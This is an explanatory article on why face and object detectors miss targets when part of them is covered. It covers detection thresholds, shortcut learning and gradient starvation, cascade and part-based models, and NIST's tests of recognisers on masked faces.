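# How vision detectors fail when the part they rely on is covered

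## Detectors, scores and hidden regions

A vision detector is a program that reports whether and where a certain kind of object, commonly a face, person or vehicle, appears in an image. Developers build current detectors mostly by training a model on images in which people have drawn boxes around the targets, adjusting it until its output agrees with those boxes. The finished detector then runs on unmarked images, some of which differ from the training images in ways the developers did not plan for, often because something covers part of the target.

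A face detector trained only on images of bare faces may miss a woman who walks past the camera with a scarf over her mouth. People can still see that the picture contains a face, since her eyes, forehead and hair are visible. The detector computes a score for that part of the picture, and the score may be lower than it would be if her mouth were uncovered. A small drop doesn't change the result, but if the score drops far enough, the program reports no face.

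In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) tested nearly this case on the detector that Facebook then used. It found 99.5% of the faces in 417 laboratory photographs of people with uncovered faces, and 88% in 417 photographs from the same collection in which scarves covered the mouth. Facebook returned boxes without scores, so the experimenters could count the missed faces but could not tell how close the detected ones came to being missed. The detector is ten years old, so 88% is not a reliable estimate for detectors now in use.

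People cope with much more covering than that. Wilber and colleagues cite an experiment by Scheirer and colleagues in which human viewers found 60% of faces with as little as a quarter of the face visible. Google's Picasa, a photo program of the time, needed about 60% of the face visible to find as many.

### How a score becomes a detection

A detector scores many rectangular regions of an image, called candidate boxes. A region scores higher the more it resembles the targets in the training images, judged by the features the model learned to use. The developer or user sets a threshold, and every box that scores at or above it counts as a detection. A miss, or false negative, occurs when no box on a target reaches the threshold.

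A detector gives each possible face a graded score but reports only those that reach a threshold, so the effect of a covering is hard to see from the output. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (Pararajasingham, 2026) uses the YuNet face detector with a threshold of 0.8. Suppose a scarf lowers one face's score from 0.99 to 0.82 and another's from 0.90 to 0.78. The first score falls further, but the detector misses only the second face. Scores on covered faces can therefore drop much closer to the threshold without causing any extra misses, and a slightly wider scarf can then make the detector fail.

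Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a detector's box matches a face. They usually divide the area shared by the detector's box and the hand-drawn box by the total area the two cover, and require the result to exceed some threshold. Wilber and colleagues set the threshold at 10% for one of their photo sets, because its hand-drawn boxes fitted the faces much more tightly than Facebook's boxes did. Other testers use 30% or 50%.

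The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) released 10,000 hours of video from cameras built into workers' hats, after blurring the faces their detector found. A missed face exposes somebody's identity. A false alarm blurs part of the scene, often the hands or the object they are working on, which is what robot developers want the video for. The team chose a threshold that gives one false alarm in 20 frames. At that setting, their detector found 77.3% of 1,336 faces in test footage, while a looser threshold found 87.7% but gave four times as many false alarms. They also carry each detection forward and backward through the video, so a face missed in one frame can still be blurred using detections from neighbouring frames. Because the number of misses depends on the threshold, two detectors can be compared fairly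 only when both give false alarms at the same rate.

### Finding a face, identifying it, describing it

News stories tend to use "facial recognition" for three separate tasks that software does with faces. A covering can make one of them fail while the others still work.

Face detection finds any faces in an image, and recognition identifies them by comparing them with stored faces. Wilber and colleagues describe a process in which software detects a face, locates points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, warps the face to a standard position, turns it into a list of numbers and then compares it with the stored faces. When Facebook's software detected a face but could not identify it, the site asked the uploader's friends to name the person.

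A recogniser has a score and a threshold of its own. Its counterpart to the miss rate is the false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs (two images of the same person) that it fails to match. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it for N genuine pairs with scores u₁ to u_N and a threshold T:

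FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/N) Σ H(uᵢ − T)

H is 1 when the value in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the pairs that reach the threshold. A detector's miss rate has the same form if uᵢ is the best score of any box on face i.

The same report shows why it helps to keep the tasks separate. Ngan and colleagues took 89 recognition programs from before the COVID-19 pandemic, used software to draw masks on border-crossing photographs, and compared these with unmasked photographs of the same people. They set the threshold so that one impostor in 100,000 would pass when nobody wore a mask. With a wide, light-blue mask at the usual height on the nose, a program from the company Idemia failed to match 65% of genuine pairs, up from 1.1% without masks, and one from 3Divi failed to match 68%, up from 1.3%. These similar rates had different causes. Idemia's program failed to produce a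 template, the numerical description it uses for comparison, from only 0.7% of the masked images, so it nearly always made a comparison but scored the pair too low. 3Divi's program failed to produce a template from 60% of the images, so its failures mostly happened before any comparison. This division is approximate, because a program may return no template for some reason other than a missed face, and it may also build a template from the wrong part of the picture.

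The remaining task is classification, in which a program determines something about a given face, such as whether it is smiling, masked, or live rather than a printed photograph. NIST calls this face analysis. NIST's 2023 announcement *What's Wrong With This Picture?* describes a test of 82 programs that look for faked or disguised faces. Some did well on one kind of disguise, but none caught all nine kinds.

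A classifier that judges whether something covers a face usually runs after a detector. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) points out that such a classifier needs the face's location first. If the detector misses masked faces, a mask checker that runs after it will seem more accurate than it is, because the hardest faces never reach it.

### Relied-on regions and proxy features

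Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object covers part of it. The effect on a detector depends on which part is covered. The relied-on region is the part of the image whose removal lowers the detector's score most. This region depends on the model, and it isn't necessarily the largest part or the one a person would pick.

Pararajasingham's experiment included a recogniser that received only a crop around the eyes, so the region it relied on was known in advance. The experiment measured the chance that a genuine pair scores higher than an impostor pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The eye-only recogniser reached 0.92 when masks hid the lower face and 0.79 when sunglasses hid the eyes. A version that received the whole face reached 0.89 on both. The masked test included only nine people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is as expected. The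 experimenter chose the region here, but training can make a detector that receives the whole image rely just as heavily on one region without anyone choosing it.

This one-sidedness comes in two forms. Sometimes the detector gives too much weight to a real part of the object. A mouth is part of a face, so a detector is right to use it, but the detector should also work without it. In other cases the detector relies on a proxy feature, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training images but isn't what the detector is meant to judge. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) distinguishes attributes that are always part of the object ("core") from those that are merely likely to appear alongside it ("spurious"). The standard example, also used in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), is a boat on blue water. The boat is the core feature, and the blue background is an easier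 way to predict the same label.

If a face detector relies on the mouth, something has to cover the face to cause a miss, but a boat detector that relies on water can miss a fully visible boat, such as one on a trailer in a car park. It can also detect a boat that isn't there. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a spurious feature harmful when it is enough to produce the label with no object present, as when an image classifier labels a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird". Newer and larger models still make this kind of error. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) lists 124 spurious correlations that mislead models that handle images and text together. In one example, a person walking with ski poles is identified as skiing.

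Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a more exact definition. They wrote it for software that chooses between optimisation methods, but it carries over to images. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the right answer. In the training data, the spurious part adds information about y beyond what the core part provides:

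P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

In the data the model is used on, the two sides are equal, and the spurious part adds nothing. By this definition, water is a spurious cue for boats only if boats will also appear away from water. For a harbour camera, water may be a good cue, though *Salient ImageNet* would still class it as spurious because it is not part of a boat. The definition by data seems more useful for deciding whether a detector is fit for a particular place. It also fits *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, which proves that using such a cue can improve accuracy as long as the test data resemble the training data. A detector can therefore score better on an ordinary test by relying on a cue that later causes it to miss objects.

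Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model meets in use and those it was trained on. Hughes and colleagues measured the effect of a large shift by running RetinaFace, a ready-made face detector, on their hat-camera footage. At one false alarm per 20 frames, RetinaFace found 25.1% of the faces, while the detector they had trained on about 1,000 hours of such footage found 77.3%. On the pair of cameras they call the eye cameras, RetinaFace found 1.7%. Hands and tools hid some of these faces, but the cameras also pointed down through distorting lenses, and many faces were small or blurred. The figures combine the effects of all these causes, so they don't measure the effect of occlusion alone.

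Adding a mask comes closer to changing only one thing. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a follow-up to the first NIST report, tested 65 programs whose developers knew to expect masked faces. The programs' median error on masked faces was about 25% lower than that of the older programs. Even in the best cases, though, masks raised the false non-match rate from 0.3–0.5% to 2.4–5%. Some of that loss may be permanent, because training cannot restore the information a mask hides.

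### Accidental, deliberate and computed coverings

Coverings differ in how much their makers know about the model. The most technical is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to change a model's output. Making one takes skill and some access to the model or a similar one. Much of the research on fooling detectors concerns these patches.

A person can also cover their face on purpose without knowing anything about the model. NIST's tests of disguise include a person in an N95 mask as a simple case of evasion, which NIST defines as trying not to look like oneself. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) notes that even recognition methods built to handle occlusion remain sensitive to the accessory and lighting, and argues for reporting accuracy separately for each type of disguise. Designers have also made glasses and make-up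 meant to defeat face detection in general. Wilber and colleagues found that Facebook's detector could sometimes find the face anyway, and they point out that these disguises make the wearer more memorable to other people.

Most coverings, such as a nurse's mask, a winter scarf or a hand raised to the mouth, have nothing to do with cameras. A detector's score depends only on the picture, and an N95 mask looks much the same whether the wearer is hiding or avoiding an infection. Plain coverings take no expertise and are far more common than ones computed to fool a detector, so they deserve at least as much attention. Researchers were slow to measure their effect. *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* (2023) reports no earlier survey of how accurately standard face detectors find masked faces, three years after masks had become an everyday sight.

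Accidental misses are also hard to fix by trying again, the usual remedy. If the gate rejects a traveller because of a bad angle or poor light, the traveller can look up and take a second photograph. Ngan and colleagues warn that with a mask the second attempt may fail too, because the weakness is in the program and the mask is still on.

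## How a detector comes to depend on one region and misses when it is covered

Training changes a detector only where its output differs from the boxes people have drawn. If the mouth is visible on every face in the training images, a detector that uses only the mouth can match those boxes as well as one that uses the whole face. Training then produces whichever of the two it reaches more easily.

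### Rules that fit the training images

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Most possible rules don't fit the training images, and some fit them but fail on new images from the same source, which is called overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of images but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended rule works on all of them. Developers usually make a test set by holding out a random part of the images they collected, so an ordinary test can't expose a shortcut.

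One demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A small network sorted new pictures with the same arrangement well, but did no better than chance when location no longer matched shape. The training pictures could be sorted in at least three ways: by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People sort such pictures by shape, but the network had learned to use location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as on the training images.

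A shortcut can also be a property of the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks label an elephant. The networks treat skin texture, a real property of elephants, as enough to identify the animal.

Collecting more images doesn't reliably help, because a larger collection can contain many more examples of the same regularity. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines a regularity that people can hardly see, the traces JPEG compression leaves in a picture. It finds that these traces can interfere with the general-purpose vision models that many current systems build on.

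### Whether a mouth counts as a shortcut

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly used the term "spurious" loosely. The exact definition matters for a covered face because several definitions would not count the mouth as a spurious feature. Tanaka and colleagues, for example, define a spurious feature as one that adds nothing to the core feature once the model is in use, but the mouth remains useful wherever people's faces are uncovered.

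*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, defines shortcut use in a way that experimenters can test directly. During training, each task T comes with an irrelevant visual cue Z, so that knowing one gives information about the other (I(T;Z) > 0). The experimenters then give the robot the instruction for task A with the cue for task B. The shortcut rate is the share of these unfamiliar trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. This definition works well for a proxy feature such as water behind a boat, but it doesn't fit a mouth, because a mouth is relevant to whether a picture contains a face.

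A definition by Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, fits better, because it makes a shortcut relative: feature α is a shortcut compared with feature β. They take pairs of pictures in which one feature differs and the other stays the same. For each pair, they note whether the model's two answers agree (1 or 0) and subtract whether the two right answers agree (1 or 0). S(α) is the average over pairs that differ only in α, and S(β) the average over pairs that differ only in β. If S(α) is lower, the model relies wrongly on α, and the size of the bias is

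(S(β) − S(α)) / 2

Suppose a detector reports a face whenever it finds a mouth, and the test consists of a bare face, a masked face, a face in sunglasses and a blank wall.

| Pair | What differs | Detector's answers agree | Right answers agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face, masked face | Mouth | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Face in sunglasses, wall | Mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare face, face in sunglasses | Eyes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
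| Masked face, wall | Eyes | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The average is −0.5 for the mouth and +0.5 for the eyes, so the mouth is a shortcut relative to the eyes, with a bias of 0.5. A detector that got all four pictures right would have a bias of 0.

Li and colleagues prove that a core feature, one that always matches the right answer, can never be a shortcut under this definition. They also prove that if a core feature exists and the model is wrong on some inputs but not all, there is some shortcut relative to the core feature. Practically every detector has a shortcut by that standard, so it is more useful to measure how large a particular detector's bias is for a particular pair of regions.

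### Why the second cue stays weak

Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which measures the error on a batch of images and changes each weight to reduce it, by an amount that depends on how much error remains. Once learning one cue has removed most of the error, the remaining error does little to strengthen the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation", in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined it and worked out when to expect it.

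A logistic classifier, about the simplest program that can learn from examples, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it receives two numbers for each picture, one for the mouth and one for the eyes. For a face the mouth cue is 2 and the eyes cue is 0.5; for anything else they are −2 and −0.5. A hidden part gives 0. Both cues therefore agree with the label in every training picture, but the mouth cue is stronger. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a total s, and converts the total into a confidence that the picture shows a face:

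p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Both weights start at zero, so the first confidence is 0.5. The error signal for a face is 1 − p, which is also 0.5 at first. At each step, a weight grows by

learning rate × (1 − p) × cue

The mouth's weight therefore grows four times as fast as the eyes' weight. The classifier multiplies each part's weight by its cue to get that part's contribution to the total. This brings in another factor of four, so the mouth contributes 16 times as much as the eyes throughout training. When the total for a face reaches 5, the mouth supplies 4.71 and the eyes 0.29.

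| Visible parts | Mouth's contribution | Eyes' contribution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.71 | 0.29 | 0.993 |
| Mouth only | 4.71 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Eyes only | 0 | 0.29 | 0.573 |

With a threshold of 0.7, sunglasses make almost no difference, but a mask causes a miss. The eyes were a reliable cue, since they matched the label every time. A classifier trained on the eyes alone would also reach a total of 5, but it would need 17 times as many steps.

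By the time the total is 5, the error signal on a bare face has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.007, so longer training hardly helps. To give a confidence of 0.7 on their own, the eyes would have to contribute 0.85, which means a total of about 14.4 with both parts visible. At a constant learning rate with small steps, reaching that total takes roughly 12,000 times as many steps as reaching 5. A masked face in the training set would have a much greater effect, because the classifier's confidence on it is 0.573. The resulting error signal of 0.427 is more than 60 times the signal from a bare face, and all of the correction would go to the eyes.

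In the definition by Pezeshki and colleagues, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to j:

dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Here z*ⱼ is the response to feature j at the end of training and sᵢ is the strength of feature i. The classifier above behaves this way. If the mouth cue were 4 instead of 2 and training again stopped at a total of 5, the eyes' contribution would fall from 0.29 to 0.08. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs in a simplified network that learns two features of unequal strength, if the features overlap in the training examples.

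Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the blocking effect in animals. An animal that has already linked a flash of light with food sometimes fails to link a second, equally reliable signal with food.

### How well the explanation holds up

Pezeshki and colleagues first trained a network on two groups of points that only a curved line could separate. They then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now used the points' horizontal position and ignored their vertical position. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard methods against overfitting did not bring the curved line back.

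They also used handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network with standard training scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test images, close to the 75% ceiling set by deliberately wrong labels, so the shapes contained enough information to do much better. This result alone is weak evidence for starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and any good learning method would have used it.

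In the next, more convincing step of the experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident and so keeps the error signal from fading. The networks trained with and without the penalty had both learned the colour cue: on blank coloured images with the colours reversed, each scored 9.4%. When digits were present too, the network with the penalty scored 67.2% and the other 23.9%. Limiting confidence had let the shapes contribute, as the theory predicts. However, the experimenters tuned the training settings on the test images, which inflates the result.

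*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes much the same process at the level of single neurons. All neurons in its network share one remaining error. Those that happen to start better aligned with the target receive larger updates. As they improve, the error shrinks for the rest, many of which stay close to where they started.

Starvation is not the only cause, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a preference for the shortcut can survive methods that limit confidence, including the penalty used by Pezeshki and colleagues. They analyse a simplified network in which the error along each direction i of the data shrinks independently, in proportion to

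e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate, t is time and λᵢ measures how prominent the direction is in the training set. Cues shared by a large group of training images have larger values of λ, so the network learns them sooner. If the images within each group vary, as real photographs do, those cues also keep more influence after training has finished. On this account, a face detector would depend on the mouth partly because bare-mouthed faces vastly outnumber covered ones, and a handful of masked faces might not be enough to change that.

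It is unclear how permanent this dependence is. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task whose right answer depends on whether two inputs agree, while a third input alone almost always predicts the answer. They prove that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. This gives the network a large margin on most examples, which then suppresses learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare. If they make up a fixed share of the data, early evidence indicates that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut.

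Li and colleagues report a more hopeful result from experiments with coloured digits, in which the network learned colour quickly but later relied mainly on the digits. Using smaller batches of images per step reduced the bias towards colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. In their theory, training on the full set at every step likewise favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each. LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights and find that training on batches also favours the shortcut, though their batches are large. Small batches seem worth trying but are not guaranteed to work, especially if the training images include no covered faces.

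Pezeshki and colleagues note that learning only the strongest cue can also protect a network from overfitting, if that cue remains reliable when the network is used.

Most of this theory concerns small classifiers rather than full detectors, which must also locate the object. But *ContextShift* (2026) describes modern object detectors as exploiting the same sort of regularity between objects and their backgrounds. It changes the surroundings of objects in COCO, a standard photo collection.

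### One failed stage in a cascade

The way a covered region causes a miss depends on how the detector combines its evidence. The Viola–Jones face detector, widely used in the 2000s and early 2010s, puts each candidate box through a series of stages called a cascade. Each stage compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in the box. If a box fails any stage, the detector rejects it and skips the remaining stages. This saves a great deal of time, since most boxes contain no face and are rejected early.

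It also means that strong evidence at one stage can't make up for weak evidence at another. Suppose a cascade has 20 stages and a bare face passes each with a probability of 0.99. If the stages are independent, the face passes all of them with a probability of

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Now suppose a covering cuts the chance at a single stage to 0.1 and leaves the other 19 unchanged:

0.99¹⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

These probabilities are illustrative. In practice the stages are not independent, and the program tries many overlapping boxes around each face, so a face missed in one box may be detected in another. Still, covering a small part of the face can reduce the detection rate tenfold if one stage depends on that part.

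The detectors Adam Harvey examined in *CV Dazzle* had about 20–25 stages. To find which patterns the stages depended on, he used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to produce the images that best matched the detector's model of a face. These images relied heavily on the dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the darkness under the nose and left-right symmetry.

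Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs, from this, beginning in 2010 with a master's thesis at New York University. It is named after the bold patterns painted on ships in the First World War to make their size and direction hard to judge. The designs reversed some of the light and dark areas that the cascade tested, while people could still see a face. Harvey tried one photograph of each of five designs on four ready-made versions of the detector, three for frontal faces and one for profiles. The detector missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations; the profile version found it in the first design. The photographs had even, passport-style lighting, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change the result. The test shows that the weakness existed, but not how often the make-up would have worked on a moving person.

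The designs relied on how one detector, Viola–Jones, worked, and they became less effective as it fell out of use. Harvey writes that the security industry dropped it between about 2013 and 2016, and he has advised against the first five designs since 2016. Detectors based on neural networks don't use the same fixed brightness tests. Facebook's detector sometimes still found a face under this kind of make-up. Harvey presented two new designs aimed at neural networks in 2020.

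### Missing parts in a sum

Part-based models, another older family, add up evidence instead of requiring a candidate to pass every stage. They typically combine a template for the whole object with templates for its parts, which can move slightly relative to one another. Good matches raise the total score, and an implausible arrangement of the parts lowers it.

Suppose a horse detector scores the whole body at 1.0, the head at 0.8, the torso at 0.6 and the legs at 0.4. The total is 2.8, well above a threshold of 2. If a wall hides the legs, the detector still has to place its leg template somewhere, and the best match might score −0.5. The total falls to 1.9, and the detector misses the horse even though its head and torso are visible. Of the 0.9 lost, 0.5 comes from the bad match and 0.4 from the missing legs.

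Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, identify this as the main disadvantage of models with a fixed set of parts. Their alternative gives each part, and the whole-body template, a switch γ that is either 1 or 0. The score has the form

F = Σ (match of each part) + Σ (fit between each pair of parts) + b(γ)

When a part is switched off, its match and its fit with other parts count as zero. The last term, b(γ), raises or lowers the score depending on how plausible that combination of switched-off parts is. With the legs switched off, the horse's score would be 2.4 plus this term, which would probably be enough for a detection.

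On photographs of six kinds of animal, this raised average precision from 25.0, the standard part-based model's score, to 32.3. Average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it gives. Not all of the gain comes from handling occlusion, because the switches also help with curled-up animals and with ones too small for their parts to be distinct. Later models also treat the object in front as an explanation for the missing part.

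### A few features in a neural detector

Neural detectors pass the image through layers of filters rather than checking a fixed list of parts. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and filters in later layers respond to larger structures. Covering part of an object could in principle do little harm if the decision drew evenly on hundreds of filters.

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that a detector can depend heavily on a few of its filters. They took AlexNet, an early network adapted for object detection, and switched off filters in its last convolutional layer one at a time. For a given kind of object, only about nine of the 256 filters made a clear difference. With every filter working, the average score for the right object was 69.2. Switching off the nine or so important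 filters together lowered it by 48.6, while switching off the nearly 250 others lowered it by 28.8. The others therefore mattered as a group, but a covering that disturbed the few important filters could lower the score more than losing all the others. Grid loss, a training method, is meant to spread the evidence out by making separate blocks of a face support the decision on their own.

The same researchers blacked out parts of objects in the image itself. Only the wheels mattered much for detecting a bicycle, and the head mattered most for a cat. The doors and wheels were important for a car, and the windows for a bus. The researchers suggest that the training photographs explain some of these differences. Bus wheels were often hidden in those photographs, so the network could not rely on them, whereas car wheels were usually visible. Many cat photographs were close-ups that cut off the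 body. If this is right, a network depends least on the parts that were often covered during training, as the two-cue classifier would.

A part's importance correlated with how much of the object it took up (0.87), so some of the apparent dependence on a region may come simply from hiding more of the picture.

Networks newer than AlexNet mix information across the image much more thoroughly. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, studied vision transformers, which let every patch of an image influence every other. They tried to predict the attributes of one part of a bird from the numbers the network computed at another. Numbers from the wrong part, such as the head when predicting attributes of the wing, worked almost as well as numbers from the right one. Some of that could reflect real birds, whose head and wing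 colours often go together. To check, they separated the parts before the network processed them, so that no information could pass between them, and the wrong part became much less useful.

Aniraj and colleagues didn't test coverings, but their result implies that in a detector built on such a network, hiding the mouth may also change the numbers computed at the eyes, even though the eyes' pixels stay the same. The detector may therefore lose evidence from the eyes that a person looking at the photograph would consider intact.

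### What the covering adds

A real covering has its own colour, texture and edges, which the detector processes like anything else in the picture. So far we have mostly counted a hidden part as zero, as if covering it only removed information.

In the two-cue classifier, suppose a scarf over the mouth looks slightly unlike a mouth, so the mouth cue is −0.25 instead of 0. With the eyes visible, the confidence then falls from 0.573 to 0.43. If a scarf covering the same area has a print that looks slightly like a mouth, the cue is +0.25 and the confidence rises to 0.707, just above the threshold, so the classifier finds the face again. The covering's appearance matters more when the classifier depends on the mouth, because the large weight that training gave the mouth cue applies to whatever is in the mouth's place.

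The colour of a covering can also affect whether a Viola–Jones cascade misses a face. A stage that checks whether the area under the nose is darker than its surroundings may pass a face with a black covering there and reject one with a white covering. When Wilber and colleagues drew bars over the eyes, Facebook's detector found about 21% of faces with the largest black bars, but 2% with white ones.

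*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports a case in which artificially covering part of an image changed how a classifier labelled other parts. After software had filled in part of the image with invented background, the researchers put an occlusion mask on it, and patches of the background changed their label to "garden spider". The mask itself seems to have caused the change, though this was a single image. Even a plain black mask can reveal the outline of what it hides. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out an aeroplane's wing, they followed its outline exactly, so the network lost the wing's surface but could still use its shape.

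## Covering the mouth, nose or eyes in face detection and recognition

Most of the face detectors and recognisers that researchers have tested lose some accuracy when only the mouth is covered, and they tend to lose much more when the nose or eyes are covered as well. They don't usually fail completely, whereas a detector that relied only on the mouth would miss every masked face. The loss also depends on whether the program only has to find the face or must identify it too.

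### Scarves, sunglasses and bars over the eyes

Wilber and colleagues tested Facebook's detector in 2016 by uploading photographs through Facebook's test accounts for app developers. Two laboratory collections showed people with and without part of the face covered. Scarves covered the mouth but usually not the nose in ARFace, while those in UMB-DB typically covered both.

| Collection | Covering | Photographs | Faces found |
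|---|---|---|---|
| ARFace | None | 417 | 99.5% |
| ARFace | Sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
| ARFace | Scarf, mostly over the mouth | 417 | 88.0% |
| UMB-DB | None | 883 | 99.8% |
| UMB-DB | Hat | 183 | 94.5% |
| UMB-DB | Hair over the face | 33 | 90.9% |
| UMB-DB | Scarf, usually over the nose too | 151 | 57.0% |

With a scarf over the mouth, the detector missed about one face in eight. With the higher scarves in UMB-DB, which also covered the nose, it missed 43%. UMB-DB was not simply harder, because the detector found nearly every uncovered face in both collections. Wilber and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference. The higher scarves covered the nose, and people in the UMB-DB scarf photographs also closed their eyes more often. Their figures can't separate the two effects.

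A third collection had 1,345 varied photographs, with labels marking facial points such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose and showing which points were hidden. The detector found 97.8% of these faces overall, but only 61.9% of those with a hidden nose tip. It also missed faces with hidden points around the mouth more often than faces with hidden points around the eyes.

These figures don't show which hidden part caused each miss because, as Wilber and colleagues point out, something that covers the tip of the nose often covers many other points as well. A hand over the nose, for example, will probably hide the mouth too. The sample is also small. The detector missed 38.1% of the faces with a hidden nose tip but only 30 faces in the whole collection, so at most 78 faces can have had a hidden nose tip. A fairer test would cover only the nose, then cover an equal area elsewhere on the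 same face.

The results for the eyes seem to conflict. Sunglasses reduced detection by only three percentage points, yet black bars drawn over the eyes prevented detection of most faces, and white bars prevented detection of nearly all. The bars were tested in a separate experiment on 100 celebrity photographs, so the 2% detected with white bars means about two faces. The experimenters also thickened the bars until they covered the whole region around the eyes, which is more than many sunglasses cover.

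Colour probably explains part of the conflict between the white-bar and sunglasses results. Wilber and colleagues suggest that the detector used the dark shadows around the eyes as a cue, and that a white bar removed that cue. Dark lenses would leave a similar dark area. Facebook's training photographs may also have included plenty of people in sunglasses, though that training set isn't public. Either way, the sunglasses result doesn't show that the detector could find faces without relying on the eyes.

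The total area covered is also a poor predictor of whether detection will fail. In another experiment, Wilber and colleagues painted black blotches over faces. When small, sharp-edged blotches covered 40% of the face, the detector missed almost all the faces, although people could still see them reasonably well. When the blotches were larger and blurrier, the detector found most of the faces. This fits the idea behind CV Dazzle that breaking up a face's pattern of light and dark can matter more than hiding the face.

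Scheirer and colleagues compared people with Picasa using one way of hiding faces, so their percentages may not apply to others. A detector may need to see more or less of the face when something else hides it. People were also not better at everything, since Facebook's detector still found 94% of faces in photographs so dark that people had trouble seeing anyone.

### What a mask does to recognition

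Once a detector has found a masked face, a recogniser still has to match it. Ngan and colleagues at NIST used 6.2 million photographs of about a million people in their July 2020 test of recognisers on faces with digitally drawn masks. The nine mask variants differed in shape, colour and how much of the nose they covered.

Because the masks were digital, the team could change the mask and keep everything else in the picture the same, which wasn't possible with the scarf photographs. But digital masks are neater than real ones. The software fitted them to each face and gave them a single plain colour, and they couldn't affect the camera's exposure as a real black or white mask might.

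Without masks, the most accurate of the 89 programs failed to match about 0.3% of pairs of photos of the same person. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, the best programs failed on about 5%. Many others did far worse, and some that failed on fewer than 1% of unmasked pairs failed on 20–50% of masked ones. A buyer who compared programs only on unmasked faces could easily have picked one that did badly on masked ones.

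The team drew the wide masks at three heights: just below the nose, at the usual height, and up near the eyes. The lowest mask comes closest to hiding only the mouth, though it also hides the chin and much of the cheeks. For the median program, masks at these heights multiplied the false non-match rate by about 10, 25 and 36, respectively. Results varied very widely between programs, as can be seen from four of them with light-blue masks.

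| Developer | No mask | Below the nose | Usual height | Near the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Paravision | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Innovatrics | 0.6% | 5.4% | 22% | 31% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 21% | 65% | 70% |

Paravision's program matched nearly everyone even with the mouth covered. Idemia's failed on a fifth of genuine pairs when the mask stopped below the nose, so for that program covering the lower face had a good part of the effect of covering the whole face. All four programs received the same pictures, so the pictures still contained enough information to match nearly everyone. Most of Idemia's loss must therefore have come from the program rather than from what the mask hid.

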